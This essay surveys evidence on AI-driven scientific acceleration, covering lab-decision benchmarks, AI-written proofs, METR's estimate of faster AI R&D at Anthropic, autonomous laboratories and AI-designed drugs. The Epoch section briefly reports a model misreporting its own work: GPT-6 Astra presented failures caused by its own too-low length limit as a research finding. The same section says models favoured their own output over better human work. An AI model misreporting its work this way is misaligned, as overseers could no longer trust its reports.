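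In one task, a compound that kills cells also set off an unusually strong warning signal inside them within 15 minutes. Nobody had tested whether the signal caused the deaths or only accompanied them. Four of the five agents designed the right test but ranked it second. Reilly and colleagues then gave Astra the same task with one added sentence: "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." Astra ranked the test first, and its score rose from 20% to 75%.

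For five decisions that every agent had got wrong, Reilly and colleagues added sentences that pointed Astra to evidence it already had, without stating the answer. Astra then made all five decisions correctly, in one run each, though on one task its overall score rose by only five points. They conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably use it.

That seems right, but whoever wrote the hints already knew the answer. Much of what an experienced researcher contributes is knowing which evidence matters, and the agents lacked that knowledge. The result is more encouraging where a hint would apply to many projects. For example, a laboratory could put the question about causes and bystanders into an agent's standing instructions. In another task, all five agents judged a DNA sample by its highest peak and ignored signs that much of the DNA was still uncut. The hint for that task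 would be harder to prepare, because someone had to know in advance which part of the graph the agents would overlook.

Ranking the right test second would have added one extra round of laboratory work, or none if the laboratory could run both tests at once. When experiments take weeks, repeated mistakes of this kind could still double the length of a project. An agent that never thought of the right test would set a project back much further, and LabBench's overall scores don't distinguish between these cases.

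The benchmark has other weaknesses. It is small, each agent attempted each task only once, and there is no human score, so nobody knows whether a good biologist would get 50% or 90%. The laboratory's own decision may not have been the best one available. Gamow Labs, the start-up that made the benchmark, also advertises that it can produce such tasks on a large scale, so it has an interest in showing that AI developers need more of them.

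### Predicting by calculation and by eye

AI's ability to predict physical behaviour depends heavily on how the problem is presented. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3. Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

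Some of these problems are about ordinary matter. One asks for the size of the disturbances that develop in a fluid flowing over a flat plate. No physicist could picture the answer, so the solver has to simulate the flow and measure the result. Astra can evidently predict physical behaviour very well when someone has described the situation precisely and the equations are known. It also needs little help from the literature, since it still solved 46 of the problems without web access.

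Its one failure was on a problem that ran in the opposite direction, where the task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. None of the five agents in the study found one. Experimenters often have to reason this way, from data back to a cause. But this was a single problem with slightly tricky wording, so the failure may not mean much.

Judging what can happen next in a scene is a different skill, which people begin to learn as infants. Researchers often test it with pairs of videos, one ordinary and one showing something impossible, such as a ball that vanishes behind a screen. The model has to pick the impossible one, so guessing would score 50% on average.

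In *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos* (2025), Garrido, Ballas and colleagues found that V-JEPA, the forerunner of Meta's world model V-JEPA 2, scored 98% on an early test of this kind. The model had learned only by predicting missing parts of ordinary videos. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues then built *IntPhys 2* (2025), a harder test with more complex scenes. Most models scored close to 50% on it, while people were nearly perfect.

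Video generators had a related weakness. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Motamed, Culp and colleagues filmed simple physical experiments and had the systems continue each film from its opening. How realistic the continuation looked had little to do with whether the objects moved correctly. A realistic clip is therefore a poor substitute for a recording of a real experiment, which matters for plans to train robots on generated video.

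These results are more than a year old, and today's best models may do much better. The tests also cover everyday objects such as balls and blocks, so a high score wouldn't show that a model could predict how a battery coating dries.

### Comparing the tests

| Ability | Test | Models from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual skill | Beginners at the bench | Mid-2025 | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
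| Manual skill | Measuring resin with automated equipment | 2026 | Success fell from 87% to 33% as the resin got thicker |
| Judging what to try next | Novices answering biology questions at a computer | Mid-2025 | About 4.2 times as accurate with models |
| Judging what to try next | Reading laboratory data (BioBasicsBench) | Autumn 2026 | 67% of points |
| Judging what to try next | Laboratory decisions (LabBench) | Autumn 2026 | 41% of criteria |
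| Predicting behaviour | Physics calculations (TheoPhysEval) | Autumn 2026 | 49 of 50 |
| Predicting behaviour | Spotting impossible events (IntPhys 2) | 2025 | Most models near chance |

Some tests fit their row only loosely. For example, the computer-based biology questions also tested plain knowledge. Reading data, too, is only the first step in deciding what to do about it.

In three of these tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on physics calculations, 67% on reading laboratory data and 41% on laboratory decisions. Part of this drop comes from how people built the tests, not from how close the work is to the bench. Chandra and colleagues kept problems that AI could solve because they wanted a representative sample of research calculations, whereas Gamow Labs reworked any task that a model passed too easily. The physics problems also had definite answers that a program could check, while LabBench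 measures agreement with what one laboratory chose to do.

The rest of the drop probably does reflect poor judgement, which isn't confined to laboratories. Chandra and colleagues report that when they asked agents to suggest new physics problems, the agents dwelt on details that a physicist would find uninteresting. The agents were also bad at switching to a simpler, equally interesting question when the original proved too hard. These are impressions that Chandra and colleagues say they couldn't quantify. If the impressions are right, though, AI has trouble deciding what to work on even in a field without experiments.

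Poor judgement wastes more time in physical technology than in the software loop, because each round takes longer, but AI's judgement may improve. GPT-6 Astra scored 23 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on BioBasicsBench. Gamow Labs has published LabBench scores for only one generation of models, so it is too early to say whether AI is improving as quickly at choosing experiments as at reading them.

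## Mathematics, code and AI research, where feedback is fast

AI's strongest results so far are in mathematics, where checking an answer takes little time and no equipment. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

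The theorem compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. Both take every possible choice of one number from each row, with no two in the same column, and multiply the chosen numbers together. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the other half. The minus signs allow a shortcut, so the determinant of a table with 30 rows takes about 9,000 multiplications, while the best known methods for the permanent take more than ten billion. VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent has no shortcut of this kind, which a proof can establish but no amount of testing could.

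Nine days later, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers then confirmed it, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026). In October, Axiom Math had announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents directed by the company's staff produced the computer-checked proof in 24 days, according to its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

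### Why proofs suit AI

Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP come with versions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If a step doesn't follow from the axioms or earlier results, Lean rejects it and displays what remains to be proved. An AI can try a step, read the error and try again many times an hour, and thousands of copies can do this at once. Developers can also train the next model on the proofs that pass, without paying anyone to judge them.

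A proof in Lean can't depend on tacit knowledge, because Lean rejects a proof with a missing step. The physicists Collins studied, by contrast, could leave the length of a wire out of their papers without noticing. Axiom Math's project exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

Mathematicians had already done part of the work, though, by choosing these problems and stating them exactly. Lean's error messages also don't show whether a valid step brings a proof closer to completion, so an AI needs good judgement to find a long proof. The models evidently have good judgement in mathematics, but it may not carry over fully even to programming. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index by field. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167,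 although Astra led the index overall.

### From more code to faster research

AI research is harder to check than a proof. A computer can immediately check whether a program runs, but finding out whether a new training method is any better may take an expensive experiment.

AI has quickly taken over most of the coding at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that the company's engineers now produce eight times as much code as they did between 2021 and 2025. AI handles a smaller share of whole projects, but that share is also growing quickly. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026,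 up from 1% in March.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much the extra code raises research productivity. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. In a standard formula that gives the two halves equal weight, eight times as much code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to a factor of 2, since half of the work is no faster than before. Kwa's figure is higher because his formula lets extra code partly replace other work. For example, a researcher might run ten versions of an experiment instead of spending a day thinking about which one to run.

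The eightfold figure gives that assumption some support. If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, they could have at most doubled their output of code, by spending all the time they saved on the other half of their work. They produced eight times as much code, so the proportions can't be that rigid unless much of the extra code is useless.

Some of the increase in lines of code may not reflect greater productivity. In an earlier METR trial, programmers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines for comparable tasks when they could use AI. Kwa also describes colleagues building tools they would never have bothered to write by hand. If AI's code is 1.8 times as wordy, the real increase is about 4.4 times, and researchers are only about twice as productive.

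Anthropic's progress speeds up by less than its researchers' productivity, because research also needs chips. Kwa uses a rule of thumb that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power a weight of 0.45. Researchers who are 2.8 times as productive would speed up progress by 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8 times. To double the pace, they would have to be 3.5 times as productive. The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing power, so the gain would be smaller if labour were a poorer substitute for computing power. Other researchers at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

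### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure whether models are improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does this with data that Anthropic doesn't normally share. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. METR took no payment, and its team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

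METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement behind this is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also believable |
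| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent gains look bigger than they were, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

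METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of it. If that guess is right, Anthropic would have sped up to about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI multiplied that by about 1.7 to reach 2 times. That factor is close to Kwa's result, but both numbers are too uncertain for the match to mean much.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public can't see the reasons for this finding. One reason to trust it is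 that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Anthropic's public statement in August was more cautious, acknowledging a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. The public wording was accurate, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

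A doubled pace is an explosion only if it keeps rising, and Naam estimates that the loop is still several times too weak for that.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind also uses AI to write most of its production code, yet in October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

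The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview with the Financial Times on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four of them, including Argon, in five weeks. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the self-improvement loop runs by itself.

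Both accounts can be true if Kavukcuoglu meant any use of AI to design, tune and debug new models. Four releases in quick succession don't necessarily mean that capability is rising faster, because the models trade off speed and depth differently. The October report deserves more weight because it contains measurements, while an interview about a company's newest products is partly advertising.

DeepMind's and Anthropic's figures may differ because the companies use AI differently or because their indexes measure different things. Either way, DeepMind's figures are evidence that a company can let AI write most of its code without making much faster progress. If so, writing code was probably not what limited the company's progress.

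### Research without a quick check

Anthropic's own tests show how much the pace of improvement depends on the task. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* describes a test in which a model must speed up a program that trains a small AI. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The task is ideal for trial and error because the model can time the program after each change and see whether it got faster.

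Judgement improved less. In another test, the models saw records of research sessions up to the point where the researcher was about to take a wrong turn. Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. This doesn't show that the model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers in general, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher went wrong.

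Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work and grades them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended ones. Epoch had already removed one task, making simple charts, because Fable could usually do it on the first attempt.

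In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A researcher who spots this can raise the limit and probably rerun the pilot the same day. If a model running a laboratory made a similar mistake with cell cultures, it could waste weeks.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in November none of six models met the employee standard on any task. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would be a serious fault in a loop where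 AI has to judge its own improvements. The gap between Fable and Astra is also a reason for caution about METR's estimate, because models with the same benchmark score can perform very differently at real work.

Epoch's staff study AI but don't train it. Salvaggio describes a test closer to the work of an AI company. Its organisers took research questions from unpublished papers that scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. AI agents had to design experiments to answer the questions, run them and interpret the results, and the scientists then graded the work. The agents handled the engineering but failed at the rest. They ignored feedback and kept going when an approach had clearly failed. The scientists may have favoured their own way of answering the question, but persisting with a failed approach would be a fault whichever method they preferred.

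In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) argues that weaknesses like these will stop self-improvement from running away. An explosion requires that models can keep improving themselves, that each gain is bigger than the last, and that losses don't grow. Lambert expects models to become central to their own development, but he expects friction to undermine all three conditions, so that progress is closer to linear than exponential.

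His main reason is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but lower error does not always make a model more useful. He thinks the best researchers stand out by making many ideas work together. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful one, lies in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. He also expects more duplicated work as companies add more agents. That would mean a low λ in the growth equation, so even millions of artificial researchers might add much less than one would expect from their number.

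Lambert wrote this in March, and a doubling of Anthropic's pace since late 2025 doesn't look much like linear progress. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where Lambert also expected agents to do well. The results from Epoch and the NeurIPS questions fit his argument better. The weakness may not last, however. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI was sometimes better than people at predicting which ideas would work, and a model that could do this reliably would waste fewer experiments.

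### Frictions that are already physical

These records show hard-to-automate tasks more clearly than the other three frictions. The tasks are hard to automate mostly because they require judgement. Automatic checks have eased the shortage of training data in mathematics and code, but no program can check whether an experiment was worth running. Diminishing returns are harder to detect. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no strong sign of them at Anthropic, but a company can mask them for a while by putting more chips and AI labour into its research each year.

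The supply of chips is a physical limit because factories have to make them. Kwa estimates that computing power is tripling every year. If computing power has a weight of 0.45, that growth alone multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year, almost as much as the whole gain from AI in his calculation. Anthropic's acceleration therefore happened while its hardware was also expanding rapidly. It is good evidence that AI can speed up AI research when hardware is growing that fast, but much weaker evidence about what would happen with a fixed stock of chips.

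Training runs take time too. Bot Mutiny notes that METR published no separate figures for the stages of model training, so outsiders can't tell how much time Anthropic spends waiting for runs to finish. But better software can shorten a run. If a new method halves the computing needed, a three-month run takes about six weeks, or the company can spend the three months training a more capable model. Discoveries in chemistry rarely shorten later experiments so broadly.

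## Autonomous laboratories and AI-led discovery

A programmer can test an idea within minutes and run thousands of tests at once. Autonomous laboratories are an attempt to give chemists and biologists something similar. Software chooses the experiments, robots carry them out, and the results go back to the software.

### How the loop works

People first choose a goal that a machine can measure, such as the yield of a protein. Software then proposes a batch of experiments. One program rejects any that the equipment can't carry out, and another turns the rest into instructions for each machine. Robots measure out the ingredients, heat or incubate them, and carry the samples to an instrument. The software analyses the readings and proposes the next batch.

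People still do a lot of work around this loop. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes a night at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix and grind powders, bake them, and X-ray the results to identify what they have made. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, everything stops. The robots can't always restart on their own, so an alert wakes a graduate student, who checks the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem from bed. Early on, researchers had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

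A jam is easy to notice, but *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists harder problems, including silent failures, drift, contamination and mixed-up samples. If a blocked nozzle delivers half the intended liquid, the instrument still gives a reading. Software that doesn't check the reading will use a wrong result to design the next batch, whereas a technician standing nearby might see that the well is half empty.

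### A cheaper protein in six rounds

In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that builds robotic laboratories, published a detailed test of such a loop. They used it to improve cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without living cells. Technicians break open bacteria, keep the protein-making machinery, and mix it with DNA and many chemicals. The ingredients interact, so the best recipe is hard to work out by reasoning.

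The team wanted to lower the cost per gram of a protein that glows green. According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, they chose this protein because its glow is a fast, unambiguous signal. A machine can therefore score every recipe without human judgement.

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab...* (Smith, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes six rounds of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed plates of 384 tiny wells, each plate holding four copies of 78 recipes. Ginkgo's robots in Boston mixed the recipes, usually incubated them for 20 hours, and measured their glow.

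| Round | Plates | What GPT-5 had to work with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | Only what it knew from training |
| 2 | 32 | The results of round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | Some extra ingredients that it had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | The internet, data-analysis tools, the best published recipe, and better DNA and cell extract |
| 5 | 62 | Much the same as in round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | The same, with designs now ranked by experts' criteria |

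The 480 plates in the table held 29,527 different recipes. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives larger totals of 580 plates and 36,000 recipes, as does the paper's discussion. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published recipe, which made it for $698.

GPT-5's best recipes used a lot of a cheap buffer, which stops the mixture from becoming too acidic, and a moderate amount of phosphate. They also used cheaper forms of the building blocks of RNA. GPT-5 had suggested several of the published recipe's important ingredients before it saw that recipe. This is good evidence that the model can pick promising experiments, at least in a field with a large literature.

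Ginkgo's staff did everything the robots couldn't. They made the cell extract and the stock solutions, loaded and unloaded the machines, and wrote all the robots' instructions. Early in round 1, GPT-5 noted that copies of the same recipe were giving very different results, with a spread of more than 40%. Staff diluted some solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solid particles. The typical spread then fell to 17%.

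It is hard to tell how much of the 40% saving came from GPT-5's choices. The cost per litre of mixture fell by 23%, and each litre made 27% more protein. The paper's figures imply that more than four-fifths of the saving per litre came from using less cell extract and DNA, the two most expensive ingredients. But the standard protocol put the same amount of both into every well, so GPT-5 probably didn't choose those amounts. Some of the extra protein may have come from the better extract and DNA that staff introduced before round 4. Performance jumped in that round, but too many things changed at once to tell which mattered most. The study also didn't compare GPT-5 with an ordinary optimisation program using the same number of plates.

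Only two of the 480 plates that reached the robots had fundamental faults in GPT-5's design. On one, GPT-5 included so many ingredients that the recipe called for a negative amount of water, and staff ran the plate anyway with a slightly larger total volume. On the other, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in GPT-5's part of the recipes. The low error rate is due in large part to the checking program. Smith and colleagues had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as they needed because some failed the check.

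The timing matters more for takeoff. GPT-5 took about an hour to analyse each round and design the next, and incubation took 20 hours. At that rate, six rounds would take a little over five days if all the plates in a round ran side by side, but the project took six months. Smith and colleagues don't account for the rest of the time, but some of it must have gone into preparing materials, buying ingredients, improving the process and running hundreds of plates. The last three rounds, which came after most of those improvements, took two months. The chemistry itself caused little of the delay, and more robots and better organisation could have removed much of the rest. A sceptic therefore can't assume that laboratory work already goes as fast as nature allows.

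OpenAI says the results cover one protein and one system, and that the work still needed experienced operators. It also says the results can depend on oxygen and the shape of the container. For example, the cheapest recipe made 3.04 grams per litre in small tubes filled by hand, but 0.29 in the robots' plates. When staff tried another of the top recipes on twelve other proteins, six appeared clearly on a standard test and a more sensitive test detected nine.

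### Hours saved on ideas

Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, both described in Nature on 19 May 2026, automate the thinking but leave the experiments to people. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a team of AI agents in which some propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and a ranking agent compares them in pairs in a kind of tournament. *Kosmos* (2025), a paper from Robin's developers about a later system, notes that Co-Scientist doesn't perform or analyse experiments.

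Co-Scientist's suggestions have done well in early tests. Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia...* (2026) reports that it picked a compound that nobody had tested against a type of leukaemia. The compound killed leukaemia cells at concentrations up to 18 times lower than those that harmed healthy cells. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a comparison with Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher who was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He picked two drugs and Co-Scientist picked three. Neither of his worked in human liver cells, but two of Co-Scientist's did. The result is encouraging, but five drugs are too few to show that Co-Scientist is better at choosing drugs, and Google selected the example.

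The same essay describes the experience of José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His team had spent most of a decade working out how some antibiotic-resistant bacteria acquire tails from viruses and use them to spread between species. Before the team published its answer, he put the problem to Co-Scientist, which listed five possible explanations within two days and ranked the right one first. Penadés thought the idea would have saved his team years, and it probably would have. But Co-Scientist supplied only a hypothesis, which he could recognise as right because his team had already done the experiments. A team that got the same list at the start would still have had to test the first idea, and perhaps the other four.

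Robin covers more of the process. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues applied it to dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2025). Robin read the literature and proposed helping certain cells in the eye to clear away debris. People tested ten drugs it suggested. Robin analysed the data, found one that worked, and proposed an experiment to show which genes the drug had affected. It then suggested a second set of drugs. The best of these was ripasudil, which Japanese doctors already use for glaucoma. In the laboratory, ripasudil nearly doubled the amount of debris the cells took up.

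Robin's developers estimate that it cut the thinking in one cycle of discovery from about 900 hours to less than two hours. For one person, 900 hours is about five months of full-time work. The whole project, including building Robin, took two and a half months, so the laboratory work can't have taken longer than that. If it took two months, one researcher who did all the thinking and then all the tests would have needed seven months, and Robin would have reduced that to two. The thinking became more than 400 times as fast, but thinking and testing together would be only about 3.5 times as fast, as Amdahl's law would predict. A second cycle would save at most another five months of thinking and would need its own laboratory work.

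Another company, Latent Labs, has measured a similar gain in design. Its agent, *Latent-Y* (2026), designs nanobodies, which are small proteins that bind to a chosen target as antibodies do. Design campaigns were 56 times as fast with the agent as experts estimated they would be without it. The designs worked for six of nine targets, which is an impressive success rate, but people had to make and test the proteins in the laboratory to find out which six.

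Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine, who wrote a commentary on Co-Scientist and Robin for Nature, thinks their successful hypotheses mostly recombine facts that were already in the literature. That seems a fair description of the ripasudil hypothesis. Rodriques and colleagues have a partial answer, because Robin also proposed treating the disease by altering the cells' daily rhythm, which as far as they know nobody had suggested before. Recombining known facts can also be very valuable when there are too many papers for anyone to read. But it means these systems depend on experiments that other people have already done and described.

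### The A-Lab and its critics

When an autonomous laboratory also interprets its own results, mistakes can build up quickly. The A-Lab's first big paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, appeared in Nature in November 2023. Over 17 days, the lab's robots tried to make 58 compounds that a computer had predicted would be stable. The team reported that they had made 41 of them and that these were new.

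The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and software compared each product's pattern with the expected one. Chemistry World (2024) reported that the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop repeated the analysis and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

Their main objection concerned disorder. In many solids, two kinds of metal atom share the same positions at random. Ordered crystals, in which each metal has its own positions, are much easier to calculate, and all the A-Lab's predicted structures were ordered. Palgrave said that two-thirds of them were just ordered versions of known disordered compounds. A chemist who knew that the metals often mix would have suspected this, but the software treated each ordered version as a separate material. Palgrave also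 said the software read the X-ray patterns at a "completely novice human level".

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied that a person could certainly do a better analysis, but that his team had wanted to show what the laboratory could do by itself. About two years after the original paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the prediction software and not necessarily new to science. They also checked the X-ray patterns by hand, confirming 36 of 40 reported successes and finding the other four inconclusive. They dropped one more compound because it had been in the training data by mistake.

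The critics were right about novelty, but the correction supports the claim that the robots usually made the intended materials. Powders are difficult for a machine to handle because they often need grinding before they react, but the A-Lab managed it about 20 times a day. Its worst mistake was in interpreting its results, which required chemists who knew about disorder. That knowledge is part of physical intuition, but a better model could learn it from textbooks and databases, without handling materials itself.

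Sisson reports that the A-Lab now works at about 100 times the speed of a human researcher. A custom AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next experiments, while people set the direction and refine the machines. The speed advantage is much smaller when each experiment depends on the one before, because automation doesn't shorten the time a sample spends in the oven.

Google has also begun to connect its agents to laboratory equipment. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (2026), Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues linked Co-Scientist to a partly automated reactor that grows thin films from hot gases. Co-Scientist designed a safer way to make MXenes, a family of materials made of very thin sheets, and the reactor produced a layered material with important structural similarities to a MXene. The result is promising, but given the A-Lab dispute, structural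 similarity isn't enough to establish what the material is.

In October, Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* described agents that work with laboratory robots to design molecules in fast, repeated cycles. The agents found proteins that bind to cancer targets about as tightly as the best of Latent-Y's. Binding suits these cycles because an instrument can measure it directly. But a protein that binds to a cancer target may still fail as a drug, for instance because it also harms healthy tissue.

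### The measurements behind AlphaFold

AlphaFold is the best-known case of AI replacing laboratory work. It predicts a protein's shape within minutes or hours, while a biologist could take months or years to measure one.

Biologists traditionally had to crystallize a protein and X-ray the crystals to measure its shape, and some proteins rarely form crystals. In 1971 they began collecting the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which started with seven structures. By 2020, when Google DeepMind trained the version of AlphaFold that made the system famous, the archive held about 170,000. Biologists had also run a contest every two years since 1994, in which teams tried to predict protein shapes that someone had just measured but not yet published. So DeepMind had plentiful data in a standard format and a reliable way to tell whether its predictions were improving.

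AlphaFold has since predicted about 200 million structures, more than a thousand for every one in its training data. Half a century of slow measurement made this fast prediction possible, so AlphaFold is a poor guide to fields where nobody has done the measuring. The A-Lab is a small example, because its predictions didn't cover disordered crystals, a kind of structure that many real materials have.

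Autonomous laboratories could fill some of these gaps. OpenAI and Ginkgo's loop generated almost 150,000 data points in six months, nearly as many as the protein structures AlphaFold was trained on. But each data point records how brightly one protein glowed, while each structure gives the positions of thousands of atoms. Robots can quickly build a large archive of simple measurements, but someone may first have to invent a faster way to make complicated ones.

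### A drug that has to wait for patients

Designing a drug quickly saves little time when testing is slow, as the most advanced drug from generative AI shows. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for treating lung scarring and to design rentosertib, a molecule that acts on it. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (2026), the company announced that the first patient in a Phase 3 trial had received the drug on 9 September 2026. Phase 3 is usually the last and largest stage of testing before approval. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

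Insilico settled on the molecule in early 2021, after about 18 months of work. If regulators approve it in 2029 or 2030, the project will have taken ten or eleven years. Designing the molecule instantly would have saved only those 18 months and sped up the project by a factor of less than 1.2.

Biology accounts for only part of the remaining time. In late 2024 the company announced good results from a smaller trial, and nearly two years passed before the first Phase 3 dose. Funding, planning and regulatory review can cause delays like this, and all three could in principle go faster. But lung scarring usually gets worse over months or years, so doctors have to follow patients for a long time to see whether a drug slows it.

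Better design could still help indirectly. Most drugs fail in trials, and each failure can waste years of a company's work. If AI made failures rarer, useful drugs would arrive more often even if each took as long to develop as before. Rentosertib can't show whether this will happen, because it is one drug and nobody yet knows whether it will succeed.

### Which fields fit the loop

Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, describes tests in biomedicine as slow, expensive and only partly informative, unlike checks in mathematics. The wait for results also varies enormously within the laboratory sciences, often even between two questions about the same product.

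| Question | Wait for one result | What a machine can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Does this recipe make more of a glowing protein? | About a day | Brightness |
| Does this thin film turn more light into electricity? | A day or less | Electrical output |
| Is this powder the intended compound? | Hours to days | X-ray pattern, which can mislead |
| Will this solar cell last 25 years outdoors? | Years, unless a faster ageing test is reliable | Electrical output |
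| Does this drug slow lung scarring? | Months to years | Patients' lung capacity |

The first two questions fit the loop very well. The samples are small, the robots mostly handle liquids, and an instrument scores each result. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* describes one system that can make and test an estimated 216 thin-film devices in a working day. Another system varied ten settings in making perovskite solar cells, a promising but often short-lived type, and reached an efficiency above 23%. Designing proteins that bind to a target also fits the loop well.

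Powders and other solids are less suited to automated laboratories, because they are harder for robots to handle and the readings are harder to interpret. Better robots and models could change that. But the last two questions in the table would still involve waiting, even if the machines worked perfectly. Google DeepMind also warns that automated laboratories are expensive and suit only some fields.

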